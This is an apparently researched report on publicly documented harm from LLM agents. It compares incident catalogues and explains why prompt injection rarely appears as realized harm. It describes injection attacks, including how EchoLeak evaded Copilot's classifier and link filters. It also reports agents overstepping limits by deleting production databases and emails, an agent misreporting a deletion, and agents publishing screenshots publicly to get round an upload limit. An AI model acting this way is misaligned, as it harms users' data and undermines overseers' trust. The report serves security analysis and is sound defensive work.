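# Real-world harm from LLM agents: what has been publicly documented, and why damage from prompt injection is rare in the record

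## LLM agents, prompt injection and the steps from an attack to a public report

A large language model (LLM) is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and it can produce only text. An LLM agent is a program that lets such a model use tools. The model chooses which tools to call, and the program runs them and returns the results. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists the common kinds. Coding agents run commands on a computer, personal assistants manage a user's mailbox, browser agents fill in forms on websites, and wallet agents send cryptocurrency. People have lost data or money because of agents of all these kinds, and the public record of such losses has grown quickly since 2025. In most documented cases, the agent made a mistake during ordinary work and nobody had attacked it. Prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider's text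 makes the model follow the outsider's instructions, accounts for very few documented losses, although security researchers frequently demonstrate it on commercial products.

### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex carries out a task. The program first sends the model a prompt containing the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, some facts about the user's machine, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

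A model accepts a prompt only up to a certain length, called its context window. When a session nears that limit, the agent replaces the history with a summary. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns in *How Claude Code works* that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may get lost this way. A rule such as "ask me before deleting anything" can therefore disappear from the model's input during a long task, even though the user never withdrew it.

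A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if a person acts on it, but an agent's wrong answer may be a command that runs before anyone reads it. The extent of the damage depends mostly on the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions it can use. Claude Code can run any command that its user could type into the terminal. It copies each file before editing it so the user can undo a bad edit, but Anthropic points out that this does not protect remote systems such as databases and live deployments. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) treats failures of this sort as failures of a whole system, in which the model's behaviour does damage only in combination with the tools, credentials and authority that people have given it.

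Vendors build checks into the loop. Claude Code's manual mode requires the user's approval before every file edit and shell command. In its auto mode, the default for terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the tool's access to files and the network. Bolin notes that tools the user adds from other suppliers run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

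### Direct and indirect prompt injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the injected text into the system, for example to make a shop's chatbot ignore its developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves the text in a source such as a web page, email or bug report, where a model will read it while working for somebody else. This attacker may have no access to the system itself.

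Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. One of their targets was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open in the Edge browser. Instructions on the page took effect even when the user could not see them. The paper also covers other routes, including an email that a mail assistant processes automatically and text that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into a chatbot. For agents, indirect injection is more serious than direct injection because the attacker can use the access of a stranger who has done nothing unusual.

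Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he chose the name because both attacks mix trusted and untrusted content. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent exists for language models. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a 2026 study of web agents, traces the weakness to the same design,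 in which developers put their own instructions and other people's data in one stretch of natural language with no reliable way to keep them separate.

Developers use special markers to label which text in a prompt comes from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish roles by these labels. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. But when text had the style of one role and the label of another, the classifiers' output mostly matched the style. A sentence on a web page that sounds like a user's request is therefore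 represented inside the model much as a user's request would be. The degree of role confusion measured this way also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Models can still refuse malicious instructions that they read. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that the effective ones now resemble social engineering, such as a plausible business email rather than a bare command. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), a model from that family failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but failure rates were higher when attacks came through tools and outside content. It is not known whether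 better training can prevent the remaining failures. David C thinks that developers may never fully remove the weakness, while Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* is less definite about how much of it comes from the way models work and how much from the way companies train them.

### A harmless example

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, to end any summary of the page with the word "marmalade". The assistant's prompt initially contains the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then requests the page, and the assistant's software fetches it and adds its text to the prompt. The white lettering hides the instruction from human readers but not from the model, which receives only the words.

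The prompt now contains a request from the user and another from a stranger. If the model only summarises the page, the user gets a paragraph on watering and pruning. If it also follows the stranger's instruction, the same paragraph ends with "marmalade", and the user finds this odd and moves on.

Willison describes a more dangerous version, in which the page contains text saying that the user wants private data sent to a certain email address. An assistant that can only write summaries would at worst produce a strange one, but if it can also read and send the user's mail, the model may next output a tool call. A program without further checks will run that call just as it would run one the user wanted, because the basic loop has no step that checks on whose behalf the model made the call.

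### What makes an agent worth attacking

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a combination of three permissions: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instructions to find a secret and send it out. Lecture slides from UT Austin give examples for a coding agent. The private data may be access keys or unreleased source code, the untrusted content may be a bug report or someone else's code, and the way out may be a network connection or a comment on a public page. Removing any one permission stops the theft, but the task often requires one of them. An agent that reviews strangers' code has to read it, so its owner must hide the secrets or cut off its network access instead.

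The ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. An agent that can load an image from a web address can put stolen text into the address, and the attacker's server will record it. Willison also warns about users who combine tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, because tools that are safe individually may complete the trifecta together. GitHub's official MCP server completed it alone because it could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish the results.

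The trifecta describes data theft, but other kinds of damage don't require all three conditions. An agent that can delete files or pay out money can do harm without access to private data if it reads a stranger's text. OpenAI uses a more general scheme from software security, in which an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). David C says an attacker can do at most what they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on the design rule that a model should have no more privileges than a given party while it processes that party's text.

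### From a planted text to a public report

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. Later stages include getting past the model's safety training, storing the instructions in the agent's memory and spreading to other systems, and the last is carrying out the attacker's goal. An attack can skip some stages. In one demonstration described in the paper, researchers skipped two of the intermediate stages. They put instructions in the title of a calendar invitation and got Google's assistant to start a video call that streamed the user's camera.

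Their chain ends when the attacker succeeds. For the damage to enter the public record, more has to happen, and a chain built for that purpose looks like this:

1. Someone plants a payload, the text that contains the instruction, where an agent might read it.
2. An agent reads it while doing a task for somebody else.
3. The model complies.
4. The action succeeds, because the agent has the permissions it needs and no sandbox, filter or confirmation request stops it.
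5. A real person or organisation suffers harm.
6. Someone notices the harm.
7. Someone traces it to the planted text.
8. Someone publishes the finding.

Researchers who demonstrate an attack supply the first four steps themselves and normally take care to avoid the fifth. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues classify this as a demonstrated capability rather than realized harm because nobody documented a customer losing anything. Such a demonstration can also help prevent later attacks. Willison observes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws of this kind that he had collected, usually by closing the route through which the data would have left, so that the model could still follow a stranger's instruction but could not send out the result.

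The last three steps are less visible but may matter as much. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft. If the owner does find out, the planted text may already be gone from the page, and the agent's actions may look like the user's own. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Without such logs, an investigator may not be able to tell an injection from a stolen password or an ordinary mistake.

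An accidental deletion takes far fewer steps to become a public report. It needs no attacker or payload, the owner of a deleted database soon notices, and the command that deleted it is often still visible in the session. Accidents would therefore be somewhat overrepresented in the public record even if injections did just as much damage.

That may not be enough to explain the imbalance between demonstrated attacks and recorded harm. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier as saying that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against these attacks, and Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". By June 2025, Willison had listed seventeen products and features, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of data theft. Yet when Wang and colleagues sorted incidents first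 reported between January 2025 and October 2026, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. It accounted for only 2 of the 72 incidents that had caused harm outside research and testing, 62 of which involved no attacker.

A count of two public incidents can result from very different amounts of harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents read 1,000 payloads in a year and that every payload a model obeys does harm. If the defences mostly work, so that models obey only 2 payloads, and both cases come to light, the public record gains two incidents. It also gains two if models obey 200 and one case in a hundred reaches a published report, because the other 198 victims have not noticed the harm, have blamed something else, or have kept quiet.

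## What counts as a documented incident, and what the catalogues contain

Several organisations keep public lists of AI incidents. Some include an attack once researchers have shown that it works, while others include it only after someone has been harmed. How common prompt injection appears to be depends largely on which rule is used. It caused 3% of the harmful incidents that Wang and colleagues found, but its share rises to 48% if attacks that researchers only demonstrated on products are also counted.

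### Harm, near harm and possible harm

The *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. An agent deleting a customer database is therefore an incident, while a flaw in a mail assistant that nobody has exploited is a hazard.

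The OECD's monitor uses language models to apply these definitions to the news. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One OpenAI model discards groups that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets their most common label. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

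The monitor's labels work for plain cases. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage at a rental software company and labels it an incident. The labels are less reliable for prompt injection. OECD's *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) concerns a flaw that researchers at Zenity Labs discovered, but its machine-written explanation includes the claim that the flaw "led to direct harm". OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) names no victim, and its label of realized harm rests partly on "actual experiments". In OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), the models labeled one article as describing actual harm and another, on the same news, as describing only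 plausible harm. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but its labels are not a reliable count of people harmed by prompt injection.

Human editors run the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. In a near harm, something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a bank employee who stopped a transfer in a voice-cloning scam. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify.

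The AI Incident Database classes alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected" as an "issue" rather than an incident. Proof-of-concept attacks normally fall into this category. The database gives the example of altered street signs that fool image-recognition software, which it counts as an issue because nobody had yet exploited the weakness.

Under these rules, an injected instruction that an agent's own filter blocks usually does not count as near harm, so the database will contain few of the prompt injection attacks that defences stopped. It will also omit thefts that nobody has noticed, because editors cannot describe events they don't know about. The editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true, so an entry does not prove that the incident happened as alleged.

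Kumar and colleagues designed the Agent Incident Registry (AIR, first version September 2026) to separate harm from demonstrations. For each event, it records whether a real party suffered a consequence and, separately, how the event became public. ROGUE-AI (Wang and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilds reported incidents and runs current agents on them. Its catalogue includes an event if an LLM agent took an action through a tool and that action either caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. The catalogue groups demonstrations on shipped products separately and excludes attacks on research prototypes.

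| Catalogue | What it covers | An attack shown only by researchers | Who assigns the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | All AI systems, from news articles | A hazard by definition, though some entries treat it as harm | Language models |
| AI Incident Database | All AI systems, from public reports | Normally an issue | Human editors |
| AIR, by Kumar and colleagues | Agents, including vehicles and robots | Included and marked as demonstrated | A human curator and a second reviewer |
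| ROGUE-AI, by Wang and colleagues | LLM agents that act through tools | Included if the product had shipped, but counted apart from harm | Language models, with a sample checked by an author |

### EchoLeak under the different rules

In June 2025, researchers made public EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) explains that the attacker sends an email that looks like an ordinary business document but contains an injected instruction. When the user later asks Copilot about a related subject, the assistant's search component adds the email to the prompt. The model then follows the instruction and writes sensitive data from its context into the address of a link or an image.

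The researchers, from the security company Aim Security, had to get past several defences. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions missed theirs because they had worded the email as if it addressed the human reader, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025). Copilot also removed unsafe links from its answers, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the attack avoided this filter by using a link format that separates the address from the link text. A link still needs a click, so the researchers used an image, which the browser loads automatically. The browser was supposed to refuse images from unknown sites, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams address that could relay the request.

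Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak in their subtitle as the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system. The term fits the target, since Copilot was a commercial product with its normal defences switched on. Kumar and colleagues nevertheless code EchoLeak as demonstrated, and Wang and colleagues include it among the attacks demonstrated on products. It would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an issue under the AI Incident Database's default rules. Counting catalogue entries without reading these labels would give EchoLeak the same weight as the Replit deletion, in which a company lost its data.

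The evidence that EchoLeak had no victims comes from Microsoft. BleepingComputer reports that the company had no evidence of real-world exploitation and concludes that the flaw affected no customers, which goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Aim Security devised the attack in January 2025 and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, so it was open for months, and users would not have noticed a theft. Microsoft runs the service and was well placed to look for signs of theft, but neither news article describes what it checked. "Demonstrated" in AIR therefore means that no harm is on record, which is weaker than a finding that none occurred.

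### How much of AIR is realized harm

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, security advisories, researchers' write-ups, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Each record has a source they retrieved and a supporting quotation. They set aside another 52 leads for which they could not retrieve a source. One curator assigned or settled the labels, and a second person reviewed every record. The reviewer could see the labels, so the review doesn't measure how often two people would agree independently.

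AIR sorts its records by how each event surfaced. Its website (Agent Incident Registry, 2026) defines "in the wild" narrowly, as an observed attack, misuse or campaign. Events with no attacker go into a separate class called "safety failure". The table gives the figures for the whole registry and for the 336 records in which a generative AI system, such as an LLM agent, itself took the action.

| How the event surfaced | All records | With realized harm | Records where a generative agent acted | With realized harm |
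|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild (attack or misuse) | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Safety failure (no attacker) | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Only 5 of the 285 disclosures and demonstrations involved actual harm. In one, a research demonstration ran the attacker's code on the machines of 16 users who had not consented. In another, someone used an exposed release token, a credential for publishing software, to publish an unauthorised version of a package.

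The no-attacker row includes driverless vehicles and other physical systems that have nothing to do with language models. The difference between AIR's totals shows that all 44 records of this kind are safety failures, 43 of them with realized harm. Nearly half of the 92 no-attacker failures are therefore of little use for judging LLM agents. Without these records and those in which no agent acted, AIR has more records of realized harm from attacks and misuse (44) than from agents failing by themselves (34).

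Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This share does not measure how often agents cause harm, because the records include only events that somebody chose to publish, and an agent session that ends well produces no record. The share also depends on how much security researchers publish. Disclosures and demonstrations make up 242 of the 336 records. If researchers had published another 242 that involved no realized harm, the share would have fallen to 14% even though agents were no safer.

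The largest source, the security research site Embrace the Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these figures to show how strongly the result depends on its sources, not as corrected estimates.

The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realized harm appears in 54% of the records on fully autonomous systems and 8% of those on assistants. Autonomy may be dangerous, but this gap does not establish that, because 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. Researchers have tested assistants heavily, and each harmless test in the registry lowers the percentage with realized harm. AIR also counts a malware campaign with many victims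 as one record, the same as a single damaged database, so its percentages do not measure the amount of harm.

Kumar and colleagues declare that their employer sells agent-security products. This conflict of interest could affect both what they collected and how they labelled it, since the company would benefit from a long list of successful attacks. Their rule for realized harm works against that interest by keeping 280 disclosures and demonstrations out of the harm count. Their choice of sources is harder for an outsider to assess.

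The registry should show how many people or organisations indirect prompt injection has harmed, because the curator recorded how each event began and indirect prompt injection is one of the eight categories. However, the paper does not break realized harm down by these categories, so we can work out only an upper limit. Failures with no attacker cannot be injections, which leaves at most 47 of the 81 harmful records. The true number is probably far lower, because those 47 also include malicious components, conventional software flaws and people misusing their own agents.

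### Attacks and accidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues do publish a count for prompt injection. They collected 253 incidents, verified 244 and found 199 eligible. The eligible incidents are 72 that caused harm in the wild (outside research and testing, including by accident), 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, 28 cases from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports.

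Researchers mostly demonstrate data leaks, but the harm that becomes public is mostly destruction, which is also easier to notice. The 76 demonstrations that used prompt injection disclosed data in 44 cases and made unauthorised changes to systems in 27. Among the harmful incidents, the most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases, while 10 involved disclosure of data. Only 10 of the harmful incidents involved an attacker, and 8 of those attacks did not use prompt injection.

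The main causes of the real harm were agents acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database, file path or payment amount (23 cases), and agents taking a drastic step that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm (21 cases). "No attacker" means that no person was trying to misdirect the agent. The category therefore includes agents that left a test environment while pursuing their task and entered other organisations' systems, even though the victims might well call that an attack.

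Two language models from different vendors labelled every incident, a third settled most disagreements, and one author read a random 30 and agreed with the attacker and root-cause labels in all of them. When a model relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without access to the earlier labels, its labels matched them on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in 55. Even if all 6 mismatches about attackers were cases mislabelled as accidents, 56 of the 72 would still have no attacker. The count of 2 for prompt injection is less reliable, because reclassifying two cases could double it or reduce it to zero.

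Eligible incidents, which include evaluations and demonstrations as well as real harm, rose from 63 in 2025 to 136 in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the growth came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. Adjusted for the shorter period, the monthly rate grew about sevenfold for the first group and by about 40% for the second. Of the 90 no-attacker incidents across both years, 62 caused harm in the wild, but the paper does not break those down by year. The rise may partly reflect heavier use of agents and closer attention to failures from journalists and vendors.

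### Why the two catalogues disagree about attackers

The harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI include 62 accidents and 10 attacks. The most comparable part of AIR has 34 accidents and 44 cases of attack or misuse. This difference is too large to be due to chance, and much of it probably comes from how each catalogue decides what to include.

The catalogues differ most clearly on whether to count people who use their own agents to do harm, such as a criminal who has a coding agent break into companies. AIR counts this misuse, and its website puts it in the same "in the wild" class as attacks on agents. Wang and colleagues exclude it because they study why agents go wrong, and an agent that does what its malicious owner wants has not gone wrong in that sense. Both choices are reasonable, but a reader who takes AIR's 44 records as cases of outsiders hijacking agents will overestimate how often that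 happens.

Malicious components, such as a plugin that secretly copies a user's mail, explain less of the gap because both catalogues accept them. Wang and colleagues call them "untrusted components" and attribute 21 of ROGUE-AI's 199 eligible incidents to them. In AIR, they are one of eight categories of how an event began. But the catalogues differ on what part the agent must play in the harm. Wang and colleagues require that an action the agent chose caused it. In AIR, Kumar and colleagues also count cases where a system automatically fetches something with no human choice in between. They keep another 69 records, outside the 336, in which the AI was only the target. An infected package that steals an agent's credentials without the agent choosing anything could therefore appear in AIR but not in ROGUE-AI.

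Threat reports also widen the gap. ROGUE-AI doesn't count its 10 campaigns from such reports among its 72 harmful incidents, whereas AIR would classify an observed campaign as "in the wild", and as "realized" if a real party was harmed. AIR also goes back further, to 2022, while ROGUE-AI runs about two months later into 2026, when most of its no-attacker cases appeared.

Wang and colleagues dropped 45 of their 244 verified incidents, for several reasons, and do not say how many they dropped because the owner was malicious. Even if all 45 had been harmful attacks by owners, attacks would have risen to 55, still fewer than the 62 accidents, so these exclusions alone cannot explain why accidents outnumber attacks. They may have screened out other cases of misuse at an earlier stage, though, and the two teams searched in different places. AIR's channels include threat intelligence and supply-chain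 reports, where attacks are common, while the ROGUE-AI search began with a separate brief for each area where people use agents.

Neither catalogue's ratio of attacks to accidents therefore describes agents in general. ROGUE-AI is the better source on harm from prompt injection because it publishes a count and excludes misuse of agents by their owners.

### Lists that count something else

Some larger counts seem to contradict the small count for prompt injection. In their paper on the promptware kill chain, Schneier and colleagues count 21 multi-stage attacks. Their total measures how far attacks progressed and does not separate attacks that hurt someone from researchers' demonstrations without a real victim, such as the calendar invitation to Google's assistant. To find how many caused harm, someone would have to apply AIR's rule to each attack. The number would probably be small, because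 Wang and colleagues found only two harmful injections in almost two years, though their figure leaves out incidents reported before 2025 and attacks that they attributed to malicious components.

METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which contains 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. Eighteen cases come from METR's own evaluations, and 24 come from public documents, nearly all of them Anthropic's reports on its own models. A case can be included even if it caused no harm, and an agent that deleted a database by mistake would not qualify. The list is evidence of how models behave, so its cases cannot be added to a count of losses.

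In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, a separate team at Carnegie Mellon University (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identified 695 agent incidents from two general databases. They started with 1,505 records from the AI Incident Database and 2,249 from AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. Their total is high partly because they define an agent broadly. One of their examples is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love to a journalist in 2023, though it could do little more than talk. Of 30 different incidents with "agent" in the title, only 6 appeared in both databases.

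Such a small overlap suggests that each database misses many public cases. Kumar and colleagues warn against inferring unseen events from duplicates, because the sources overlap and are not random samples. Ecologists make a similar inference when they estimate an animal population from how often they recapture the same animals. But an incident with wide press coverage is likely to enter every database, while a small firm's unpublicized loss may enter none.

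The lists also share sources, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology relabels records from the AI Incident Database, and AIR uses incident databases as one of its starting points. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the security company Cyera, draws partly on the AI Incident Database and the OECD. From 7,246 public reports, it counts 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved. This count supports the finding that accidents are common, but it probably includes many of the same events as the other lists.

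Software bug trackers offer a more independent view. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and Biswas, who went through 16,586 reports about AI coding tools on the code-hosting site GitHub and identified 547 operational safety failures. This suggests that coding agents fail far more often than the incident catalogues record, mostly in cases too small for a journalist to write about. The number is not directly comparable with the 72 harmful incidents in ROGUE-AI, because a failure in a bug report may not have harmed anyone.

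## Damage with no attacker: deletions, leaks, payments and bills

First-hand accounts can show how an agent got from an ordinary task to a harmful command, whereas catalogue entries only give incidents a few labels. The most detailed accounts concern deleted databases. Leaks and unexpected bills have left less evidence, partly because the victims often noticed them late or not at all.

### Three deleted databases

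In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and, according to Wang and colleagues, had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission. But the task seemed to require a database change, and the agent had credentials for the live site's production database. The agent ran commands that deleted that database, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the public account, the cause was that development and the live site shared one database, so a command meant for testing could erase real records.

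The agent also misreported what it had done. Fortune (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying he should have challenged the agent when it said it had deleted the database, because he would have found out that it was wrong. This seems to contradict the chief executive's confirmation, unless the data was still recoverable. Either way, the agent's own statements are poor evidence of how much Lemkin lost.

The second case is better documented because the owner published a timeline. Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). He explains in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he managed the site with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup for DataTalks.Club's course platform to save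 perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them separate.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Grigorev started the work on a new computer and forgot that the state file was still on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure, so it began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. It then proposed to finish the cleanup with "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything in the state file. Grigorev still thought this would remove only the duplicates, and he let the command run.

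Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but according to Grigorev, the destroy command became dangerous only later, when the agent put the old list back. The command removed two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the servers and automatic backups. AWS found a copy of the database that Grigorev could not see in his AWS account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He now pays about 10% more for AWS because he upgraded his support plan that night to get a faster answer. Grigorev is the only source for these events, but he accepts the blame, which makes his story more credible than a complaint about somebody else's product.

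The third case involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete production data. A single request deleted the production database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

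The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

Railway later recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for the company, confirms that an agent sent the request, that the token had access to Crane's entire account, and that the customer is running again with all its data. Crane also reported the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware. The two sides still disagree about the permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token has unlimited power, but Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that Crane could have chosen. He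 concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and he treats the answer as a confession. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This is plausible, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, here in reply to an accusing question, and it is not a log of what led to the command. The safety rule quoted in the answer is also narrower than Crane suggests, since it forbids destructive commands in git, a version-control program, and the agent had called a hosting company's interface. The request the agent sent to that interface, which both Crane and Railway published, is much better evidence.

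In all three cases, there is little doubt that the agent's command did the damage, whereas the cause of one widely reported AWS outage is still disputed. The extent of the harm was harder to establish. Grigorev and Crane both feared at first that their data was permanently lost. Both got their data back, and the lasting harm was downtime, manual work and, for Grigorev, a higher bill. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page mentions the recovery, but a catalogue that relied only on Crane's first post would have missed it.

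### Deleted emails and a mistaken payment

Personal assistants can do similar damage with much simpler permissions. An assistant running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, deleted more than 200 emails after losing its user's instruction. The summary of a long session can omit such an instruction. If the instruction was only in the prompt, nothing else enforces it, and the assistant still has permission to delete mail.

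An agent with a cryptocurrency wallet caused a larger loss when it transferred about $441,000. A hosting company may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but a completed cryptocurrency payment can usually be recovered only if the recipient agrees to return it.

### Screenshots and passwords in public places

Developers often ask a coding agent to prove that a change to a screen works, and the natural proof is a screenshot. GitHub accepts images for a code review only through the browser, but coding agents work from the command line. Some agents got around this by posting the images in public repositories. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the research group Glow Labs found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations.

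At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent verifying a fix to a billing screen created a public repository in the developer's personal account and uploaded screenshots showing a utility company's billing records. The security team did not notice, because the agent ran on the employee's laptop and posted outside the company's own GitHub organisation. The images were still online when Glow Labs contacted the company. At a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week and uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features that were weeks or months from release.

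Glow Labs reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code on a harmless test project, where the agent again created a public repository when it could not attach its images to a private one. This makes the explanation credible, but it does not prove that an agent rather than a person posted each of the 13,000 images. Glow Labs named none of the organisations. Its article documents that the images were public, which is already harmful when they contain a client's records, but not how many outsiders looked at them. A catalogue could reasonably list this as one incident, even though it affected several hundred organisations.

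Some developers have published passwords and keys that Claude Code had saved in a settings file. When Claude Code asks for approval of a command, the user can choose "don't ask again". The program then saves the approved command in that file, including any password or key in the command. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

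The breakdown of that number is less clear. The Hacker News' headline reports 1,122 public copies of the file, while InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in such files and another 1,160 in older versions, shared settings and saved transcripts. InfoQ's figures add up to 2,282, which is 257 short of the total. The scale is clear enough either way, but it is debatable whether this counts as harm by an agent, because the model did not decide to publish anything; the program around it stored the secrets, and developers uploaded the files.

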